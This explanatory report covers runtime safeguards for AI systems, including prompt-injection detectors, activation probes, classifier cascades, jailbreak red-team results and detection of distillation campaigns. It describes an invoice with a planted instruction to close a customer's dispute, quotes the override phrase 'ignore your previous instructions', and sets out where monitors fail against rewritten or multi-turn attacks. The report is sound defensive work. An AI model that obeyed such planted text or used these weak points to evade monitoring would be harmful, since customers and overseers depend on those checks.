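Crafted messages also work on clean models, so replacing a backdoored model doesn't protect the bank against them. A runtime monitor has to catch them while the customer is waiting. Developers usually put several checks between the request and the reply, since an attack that looks harmless at one point may be detectable at another.

Suppose the bank allows its assistant to close disputes. A customer disputes a charge and attaches the merchant's invoice, which contains a hidden instruction to treat the dispute as settled.

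1. Input check. A small classifier scores the message and the invoice before the model processes them. The message scores 0.02 and the invoice 0.41. Both are below the threshold of 0.5, so both go through.
2. Internal activity. While the model processes the invoice, a probe scores its activity at each token. A probe is a very small classifier whose input is the model's representations instead of the text. The score jumps at the hidden line, so the software calls a larger classifier.
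3. Output check. The larger classifier examines the request, the invoice and the start of the reply together. The customer wanted to open a dispute and the reply is closing one, so the score passes the threshold.
4. Action. The software stops the reply, leaves the dispute open and sends the case to a clerk.

The software could also have deleted the invoice and let the assistant carry on, or refused the request. Any of these responses can inconvenience an honest customer when the alarm is false. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, counts an agent's task as blocked if a detector flags any of the harmless documents the task needs. If a detector flags 1% of harmless documents and each task needs ten, it blocks about 10% of tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10).

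All these checks judge one exchange at a time, so they are poorly suited to detecting model extraction.

### Checking text before the model processes it

The simplest input check searches for phrases common in attacks, such as "ignore your previous instructions". *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) describes such scanners in Vigil and Rebuff, two tools for protecting language-model applications. The scanners are fast, and a non-specialist can see why one raised an alarm, but they can miss attacks that are worded differently. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents a detector called prompt-shield, reports that pattern matching caught at most 35–45% of subtle indirect injections on three public test sets.

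A trained classifier can recognise attacks whose wording is not on any list. A developer collects attacks and harmless texts, labels them, and trains a small language model to score each text. The fifteen detectors that Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, small enough that a bank could run one on every message. Many accept only 512 tokens at a time, about a page. Some ignore anything beyond that limit, so the bank would have to split a long contract and score each piece.

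Collecting enough varied training examples by hand is difficult. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated theirs from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted categories of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on acquiring controlled chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. Other programs then translated and paraphrased them, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. A classifier trained without the permitted categories refuses too many harmless requests.

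Another check looks for statistically improbable text. Some attackers use a program to assemble a string token by token, and the result often looks like nothing a person would write. A language model can measure this as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. A customer's message of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, has a perplexity of 20. If an attacker adds ten tokens to the end, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity of the whole message rises only to about 160, but the last ten tokens alone have a perplexity of 10,000. The monitor should therefore measure short stretches of text as well as the whole. This test would not catch the line in the invoice, which is ordinary English, and it could raise false alarms on account numbers and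 bad spelling.

None of these checks removes the underlying weakness, which is that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Liu describes two kinds of defence that address it directly. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the part of its input reserved for data. They can also keep untrusted text away from the component that plans actions. At the bank, one model would plan using only the customer's request. A second, with no power to act, would read the invoice and return the amount, the date and the merchant's name. The hidden line might then falsify the amount, but it couldn't close the dispute. However, this design also prevents the assistant from following legitimate instructions in a document, such as the steps on a form that the customer wants to complete.

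*PromptArmor* (2025) uses a language model to find injected text and remove it before the agent starts work. In the paper's own tests, with GPT-4.1 as the filter, it flagged 0.56% of harmless inputs and missed 0.13% of injections. With the older GPT-3.5, those rates were 11.24% and 15.74%, so the method depends heavily on the model. Merely putting markers around untrusted text did little to stop attacks, about half of which still succeeded.

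### Altering an image or a table row

A monitor for an image classifier can check whether slightly blurring an input changes the result. If a bank's app compares a customer's selfie with the photograph on file, the monitor can run the comparison twice, once with the selfie as sent and once with a slightly blurred copy. An unaltered selfie should get nearly the same result both times. An optimised adversarial example relies on tiny, precisely chosen changes to the pixels, which blurring tends to destroy, so its two results are likely to differ.

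Suppose the original gets 0.92 for a match and 0.08 for no match, while the blurred copy gets 0.30 and 0.70. Each score changes by 0.62, so the differences add up to 1.24. For a genuine selfie whose match score fell from 0.95 to 0.93, the sum would be 0.04. The bank can run the test on selfies it knows are genuine and set the threshold at a value that few of them exceed.

Random smoothing uses the same idea to make the prediction itself more robust. Li and colleagues describe how the defender adds random noise to the input and averages the model's predictions. If 97 of 100 noisy copies of a selfie match the photograph on file, the result is stable, but if only 55 do, a person should look at the selfie. Small alterations probably wouldn't expose the masks that people wore in front of ID.me's cameras, because a slight blur doesn't remove a mask.

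The test is harder to apply to tabular data, such as loan applications. A monitor can change a stated income by 1%, but a job title has no equivalent small change, and altering one field may contradict another. A sensible version of the test changes only the fields that an applicant could easily misstate and checks whether the decision flips. Decisions on honest applicants near the cut-off will also flip, so the bank should review these applications rather than reject them automatically.

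### Reading the model's internal activity

A linear probe multiplies each number in a representation x by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

z = w · x + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

With x = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, z is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and p is about 0.73. Real representations have thousands of numbers, but the model computes them anyway to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

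The probe scores every token, and the developer has to turn those scores into one decision. Suppose a harmless token scores −2, a harmful one scores 6, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. The three prompts below each contain 10,000 tokens.

| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest single token | Highest average of ten tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| One harmless token that scores 6 by mistake | −2.00 | 6 | −1.2 |
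| Ten harmful tokens in a row | −1.99 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging the scores over a long document hides a short harmful passage, and using the highest single-token score raises an alarm over one mistake. Only the ten-token average separates the third prompt from the other two.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found the same problems when they trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. One that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, although they had trained it only on shorter text.

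They also compared this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks using published jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
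| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run and does about as well overall. It is worse on attacks that build up over a conversation and on those that another model has rewritten. Both monitors struggle with harmless security questions, because a student and a criminal may ask how the same break-in worked. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The figures in the table come from prepared test sets, not from attacks on the live service.

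### Checking the reply

An output classifier scores the reply while the model is writing it, because the bank can't take back words that a customer has already read. Sharma and colleagues train theirs to predict, from the tokens so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the software cuts the reply off. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, the classifier flagged the reply to one attack, but a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens, so the attack seemed to defeat the whole system.

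A reply can also look harmless unless it is read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced their separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply in the context of the request. This change increased the compute needed for monitoring by about 50%, because a larger model now had to check every reply.

### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier check

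A cascade reduces the compute needed for monitoring by running a lightweight check on every exchange and passing only suspicious ones to a better check. Since the first check doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without bothering customers.

Cunningham and colleagues built one cascade from two classifiers, the first about a third the size of the second. The small classifier checked every exchange and sent roughly 10% to the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it on the first check. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and sent 5.5% of exchanges to the large classifier. This reduced compute to about 0.055 units per exchange, an eighth of the previous figure.

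The probe also improves the final decision. Probes and text classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so Cunningham and colleagues combine their scores for each exchange that reaches the second stage:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

The Gemini team's cascade applies two thresholds to a probe's score. Prompts with very low scores go through, those with very high scores trigger the monitor, and a language model classifies the rest. When the language model handled about 8% of cases, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer errors. The margins of error overlap, so the evidence for the saving is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

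Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a cascade. Its first classifier only checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, then checks for harm.

### Attack success, refusals and cost at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for a deployed monitor. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions about one of these weapon types.

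Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their classifiers. In the first test, 183 active human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, with up to $15,000 on offer. Nobody found one, but that version would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable. The second version was tested with automated attacks about chemical weapons. Without the classifiers, 86% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded, and with them fewer than 5% did. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Human testers had not attacked it, so the 2025 paper didn't show that one system could be both usable and robust against people.

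Cunningham and colleagues filled much of that gap by having human testers attack four systems with low refusal rates. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Monitoring cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
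| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the first system costs about as much as the one Sharma and colleagues measured, the last system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. At the last system's refusal rate, a service that handles 10,000 messages a day would wrongly refuse about five of them.

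The compute and refusal figures are the strongest evidence here. The ranking by robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the 0.019 measured for the first system. The testers also faced different models and, in some rounds, different questions and rewards. Anthropic made all the published measurements, though the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies attacked some versions.

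The refusal rate is also low because few people ask an assistant anything close to weapons chemistry, so a monitor for that subject has few chances to raise a false alarm. A prompt-injection detector at the bank, by contrast, has to classify documents full of legitimate instructions, such as "pay within 30 days".

### Independent tests of prompt-injection detectors

Liu tested detectors on the kind of data an agent handles during its tasks. AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls for 97 tasks with no attacks present, so the 339 outputs collected were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in the data and ran the calls again to collect malicious outputs. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and also used BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables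 and code with inserted instructions.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's normal threshold on AgentDojo. For the other three columns, Liu set the threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts in that test.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
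|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (Meta) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

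PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA but nearly useless on AgentDojo. It gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." its maximum score of 1.00. Liu found 1,116 full BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, which probably explains the gap. The data also includes 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't, so training on an attack's wording gave it no advantage when the attack appeared in an unfamiliar kind of document. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent tests, was trained on agent-style documents.

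Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) got a much better result for PIGuard in *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 monitoring systems, none of them their own. PIGuard caught 92.1% of prompt injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%. The injections came from two public collections of prompts, not from an agent's tool outputs, and Liu's work suggests that this explains much of the difference. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports a similar problem with another detector, LLM Guard, which caught none of the injections at a false positive rate of 1% on a test set in which harmless prompts contained attack-like language.

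Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 95.6% of the injections in Waibl and colleagues' test but flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts. On jailbreaks, it caught 95.3% but flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. Many of those harmless prompts were innocent requests rewritten in the style of a jailbreak, so a firm that wants to block anything in that style might not count those alarms as mistakes. General language models had a median false positive rate of 14.2% on jailbreaks, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors, but most took more than half a second per prompt, while Lakera Guard took 0.21 seconds.

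Simple changes to the input can prevent some false positives. AgentDojo's outputs label each value with a field name, and when Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false positive rate on one set fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection. Marking Sheltron's input as coming from a tool cut its false positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. But neither change made a weak detector strong when Liu held the false positive rate to 1%.

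The bank could also give a general language model the customer's request and the document, and ask whether the document tries to make the assistant do something else. Two models that Liu tested this way caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent tests. They did better than most of the small detectors but not the best ones. No approach caught more than 39% of the injections that asked for a harmless but unrelated task, except PIGuard, which had trained on such examples.

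Published detection rates are a poor basis for choosing a detector, because a detector's rank on one test hardly predicted its rank on another. False positive rates were more consistent between the two agent tests, and a buyer can measure them without running any attacks. The bank could run several detectors on a month of old invoices and messages and reject any that would have wrongly blocked too many customers.

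### Adaptive attackers and the case for layers

All the attacks Liu tested came from public collections, so the detection rates are upper bounds. Adaptive attackers have defeated many defences that did well on fixed test sets, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques don't significantly reduce such attackers' success.

Defenders reply that a monitor can still be worth having if it makes attacks slow and expensive. Anthropic's tests give this some support, because the human testers adapted their attacks to what the system blocked. They found four universal jailbreaks against the separate input and output classifiers, taking an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none against the cascade of probe and classifier in an estimated 1,736 hours. The trend isn't perfectly consistent, since experts outside the reward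 programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Sharma and colleagues add that even a monitor that misses some attacks helps when an attacker needs many correct answers. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance of success at each of ten independent steps has only about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of completing all ten. Attackers who can tell that a step has failed can retry it, so the real protection is probably weaker. The argument is also less useful to the bank, because a thief needs to get only one message past the monitor.

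Defenders can also update a monitor without retraining the model it protects. Whenever Sharma and colleagues noticed a weakness in their classifiers, they revised them quickly by generating new examples instead of collecting them by hand. A bank that buys its detector has to wait for the vendor to update it. In either case, an update can be written only after someone has noticed the attack.

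## How do model providers detect extraction attempts?

A rival copying the bank's message sorter can send the same questions as real customers, so a monitor that checks each message separately can't detect the copying. The provider has to look at what an account sends over days or weeks, and often at many accounts together.

If the rival sends its 60,000 messages from 40 accounts, each account sends 1,500, and the bank would soon notice. If it uses 4,000 accounts, each sends 15, which looks like ordinary use. The bank has an advantage over a company that sells access to a language model, because the bank has to check the identity of everyone who opens an account. The company may know little more than a customer's email address and card number.

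### PRADA and the distances between queries

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first detectors to judge sequences of queries. Attackers at that time had few real images to send to the classifier they were copying, so they generated the rest, often by altering earlier images in steps of a fixed size. PRADA looks for the regular spacing this leaves between images.

1. When a client sends an image, PRADA compares it with earlier images from the same client that the model put in the same class, and records the distance to the nearest one.
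2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. It tests how closely the rest follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

Juuti and colleagues expected honest queries to pass because distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed. To measure the fit they used the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

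W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their mean, and aᵢ are constants that depend on the sample size. W is close to 1 for a normal distribution. Six benign queries with distances of 3, 4, 4.8, 5.2, 6 and 7 give W = 10.04 / 10.08, or 0.996. If four queries each lie 1 unit from an earlier query and the other two lie 5 and 6 units away, W is 18.8 / 27.5, or 0.68.

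PRADA raised no false alarms on a classifier of handwritten digits with the alarm set at W below 0.96, and it caught two attacks within 130 queries and a third after 5,560. It did less well on road signs, where it missed one of four attacks at a threshold of 0.87. At 0.94 it caught all four but raised many false alarms on a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA perhaps can't be reliably deployed everywhere. PRADA also examines one client at a time, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid detection.

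Later attacks also removed the regularity. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is unsuitable for detecting attacks such as KnockoffNets, which query the model with real images from an unrelated collection.

Juuti and colleagues describe the method as usable on any data with a suitable measure of distance, but it suits language models poorly. It compares queries within each class, and a model that writes free text has no classes. Many honest customers also run software that sends one template thousands of times with a different name or document in it, and those queries would probably resemble the ones from the car approaching the sign. Someone copying a language model, meanwhile, can send fluent and varied requests about real tasks. Providers now describe something closer to a fraud investigation, in which the text of the requests is only part of the evidence.

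### Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this covertly with its model, Claude. It claims to have found over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and says it attributed each campaign with high confidence.

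| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, metadata pointing to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

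Anthropic also correlated IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A single prompt could look innocent, and a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

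The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each (16,000,000 / 24,000). Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the campaigns lasted from weeks to months (*Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*). Over 30 days, that average is about 22 exchanges a day, which a programmer with a coding assistant could easily exceed.

A limit of 1,000 exchanges a month would therefore not have affected an average account. A limit of 300 would have cut an evenly spread one-month campaign by 55% until the operators opened about 29,000 more accounts, and it would also have blocked many paying customers. But the traffic was uneven. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each, so a limit would have hindered that campaign more than the others.

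### Later campaigns and data sharing

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times February's total for all three companies.

OpenAI reported a smaller campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the company counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The attempts did not necessarily succeed.

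Dividing these figures by accounts and days shows how little volume alone can reveal.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
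| Attempts on OpenAI's hidden reasoning | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

Only the first would stand out in a count of requests. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI started with a recognisable prompt pattern and followed related patterns to a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether one actor controlled all of them.

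Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, because banning accounts one at a time doesn't end a campaign. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of reselling or of operating from a country it doesn't serve. It runs classifiers trained to recognise extraction in single requests.

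In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers compare an account's usage with what its subscription would normally involve. They also recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and for individual accounts with the throughput of a whole company.

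None of these signals helps much when a developer buys logs of other people's conversations. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that log their users' exchanges. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service, which passes customers' requests on to another company's model. The people typing the requests may be honest users with ordinary questions. The provider can look for the reseller, but it cannot see who later buys the logs.

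Providers have also started to share their findings. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. Google's threat researchers had documented similar attempts against its Gemini models, according to Just Security. Sharing helps because the same proxy networks serve several customers. For example, some of the accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A campaign that looks small to each of three providers may be obvious once they compare payment details and timing.

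Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that by November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The company was also making its models' answers less useful to copy. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that in the company's own tests, automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

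Hiding a model's reasoning may only slow down someone trying to copy the model. OpenAI trained one student model on the exact reasoning and another on the summaries that users see. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better after initial training, but after further training it stayed ahead only when both students could use the most computing power tested.

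### Denials, and the line around legitimate distillation

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published the February accusations. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. According to its article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese development.

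When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the case in June in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, who says distillation is common across the industry and accuses Anthropic of trying to stop others from advancing the way it did. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

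Distillation is an ordinary technique. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that developers distil their own large models into smaller ones and that OpenAI sells its business customers tools for distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that these legitimate uses make illegitimate ones hard to discourage. The US companies also face a charge of hypocrisy, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, because many people accuse them of training on other people's work without permission.

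Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale copying without authorisation. A monitor can find evidence of secrecy and scale in false identities and coordinated traffic. It can't observe what a customer does with the answers, so the accusation that somebody trained a model on them always needs further evidence, such as the metadata Anthropic cites, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and uses it to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

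The agencies' advisory officially supports the companies' account, but its dates need explaining. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the discrepancy.

### Honest customers under suspicion

Anthropic's reports on these campaigns don't include a false positive rate. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but also flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest.

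Honest accounts risk being flagged when their usage is unusual, such as a university testing a model on 50,000 questions, a firm translating its whole catalogue, or a small company whose staff share one connection. Proxy services also make honest use harder to distinguish from extraction. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of those customers may not have known that the service broke Anthropic's rules.

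The effect of an alarm depends on how the provider responds. An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, if they have documents the provider accepts. The agencies' advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. A mistake is worse in that case, because an honest customer gets a degraded answer and doesn't know to complain. The benefit is also doubtful for simple classifiers, because *D-ADD* finds that small changes to a model's probabilities offer almost no protection if its top answer stays the same.

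Account-level detection also needs a lot of personal data. The provider has to keep requests long enough to compare them, and link them to payments, addresses and devices. Anthropic's September report shows how much an investigator can then read. Conversations that Chinese developers had passed on to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, most of whom probably didn't know that Anthropic would receive them. Providers could limit the harm by sharing account indicators and prompt patterns with one another, but not the conversations.

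### Catching training data on its way out

Someone trying to recover the bank's training messages may need only one successful reply, so counting accounts is much less useful. The bank can look for signs of extraction in the prompts, check the replies for training messages, and reduce what the model memorises.

A prompt may be suspicious if it contains only the opening of a document, with no question, or if someone sends it hundreds of times unchanged to collect different continuations. Another sign is a series of prompts that are identical except for the customer's name. Each of these can be innocent (people do ask models to continue their own drafts, for example), so on its own each is a better reason to check the reply more closely than to refuse.

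The reply is stronger evidence, and the bank can check it against an index of its training messages. Suppose each of the 20,000 messages has 60 words. Cutting a message into overlapping strings of eight words gives 53 strings, or 1.06 million for the whole set. The bank stores a hash of each string. It cuts every draft reply the same way and holds back any reply with, say, five matching strings in a row, which means the reply repeats 12 consecutive words from one training message.

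At 32 bytes per hash, the bank's index takes 34 megabytes. A similar index for the 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest training set would need about 8 terabytes. That is still feasible for a large developer, though looking up every reply takes more work.

Stock phrases will cause false alarms, so the bank should leave strings that many different customers have written out of the index. Exact matching also misses a reworded message that still reveals someone's debts. For account numbers, the bank can simply block any that don't belong to the logged-in customer. The bank also needs to protect the index, because anyone who obtained it could test guesses about what a customer wrote.

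Deduplication takes place before training. Language models memorise repeated text much more readily than text they have seen once, so a complaint that a customer pasted into the app 40 times is a greater risk than 40 different complaints. The bank can find identical copies by comparing hashes. To find near-copies, it can compare the eight-word strings in each message. If two messages each contain 53 of these strings and share 45, the overlap is 45 / (53 + 53 − 45), or 74%, and the bank might keep only one.

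The bank can also replace account numbers with a placeholder before it trains the model. Unlike removing duplicates, this protects account numbers in messages that occur only once, because a model can't repeat a number that was never in its training data. The sorter doesn't need the real numbers to recognise a message about a lost card.

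## How do poisoning detectors and runtime monitors differ, and where do they overlap?

The bank guards against leaks before training by cleaning its data, and afterwards by checking replies. Poisoning detectors likewise work before training and runtime monitors after it, and most of their other differences follow from this timing.

| | Poisoning detector | Runtime monitor |
|---|---|---|
| What it inspects | Training examples and signals from the training run | Requests, replies, internal activity and account histories |
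| When it runs | Before or during training | While customers use the model |
| Time allowed | Hours to weeks | Usually under a second per request; days for account patterns |
| Access needed | The training data, and for some methods the weights | Live traffic, and for probes the model's internal activity |
| Who bears a false alarm | The developer, who loses data or staff time | The customer, whose request fails |
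| Remedy | Drop the data, or retrain if the model has already learned from it | Block the request or suspend the account |
| Speed of update | Takes effect at the next training run | Can take effect within hours |

A model scanner is more like a poisoning detector than a runtime monitor, because it also runs before customers use the model and has plenty of time to run. If it raises an alarm, the usual remedy is to use a different model.

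In a similar comparison of defences, Wang and Luan rate the cleaning of training data as ineffective once a model is trained, and describe detection of jailbreaks and model extraction as "reactive only". That description is fair for extraction, because a provider may not notice a campaign until it has sent thousands of replies, but it is harsh for a monitor that blocks a jailbreak before the customer sees an answer.

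### The same arithmetic with different consequences

Suppose a developer screens 250 million documents for a pretraining set, and an attacker has planted 250 of them. That number was enough to create a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The finished model then receives 10 million requests a day, 0.1% of them malicious. The error rates below are assumptions.

| | Training documents | Requests in one day |
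|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 250 million | 10 million |
| Malicious items | 250 | 10,000 |
| Assumed detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| Assumed false positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Malicious items caught | 225 | 9,000 |
| Malicious items missed | 25 | 1,000 |
| Harmless items flagged | About 250,000 | 99,900 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 8.3% |

Precision is 225 / (225 + 250,000), or about 0.09%, for the documents and 9,000 / (9,000 + 99,900), or about 8.3%, for the requests. The poisoning detector's precision is about ninety times worse, but its false alarms do less harm because the developer can delete everything it flags and lose only 0.1% of the data, without any customer noticing.

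Reading the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of work. Only one in 1,100 would be poisoned, so even a conscientious reader would probably start to skim.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. The word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues built flagged 3.6% of clean data, which here would mean 9 million documents. Deleting that many could harm the model if they have something in common. For example, a filter that wrongly flags unfamiliar words as triggers might remove much of the text in a small language.

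The runtime monitor blocks eleven legitimate requests for every attack it stops. If its false alarms fall at random, a 1% false positive rate gives a customer who sends 20 messages a day an 18% chance of having at least one blocked each day (1 − 0.99²⁰), which few businesses would accept. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about what Cunningham and colleagues measured for their much narrower weapons monitor, this monitor would block 4,995 legitimate requests and its precision would rise to 64%.

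### What a missed item can do

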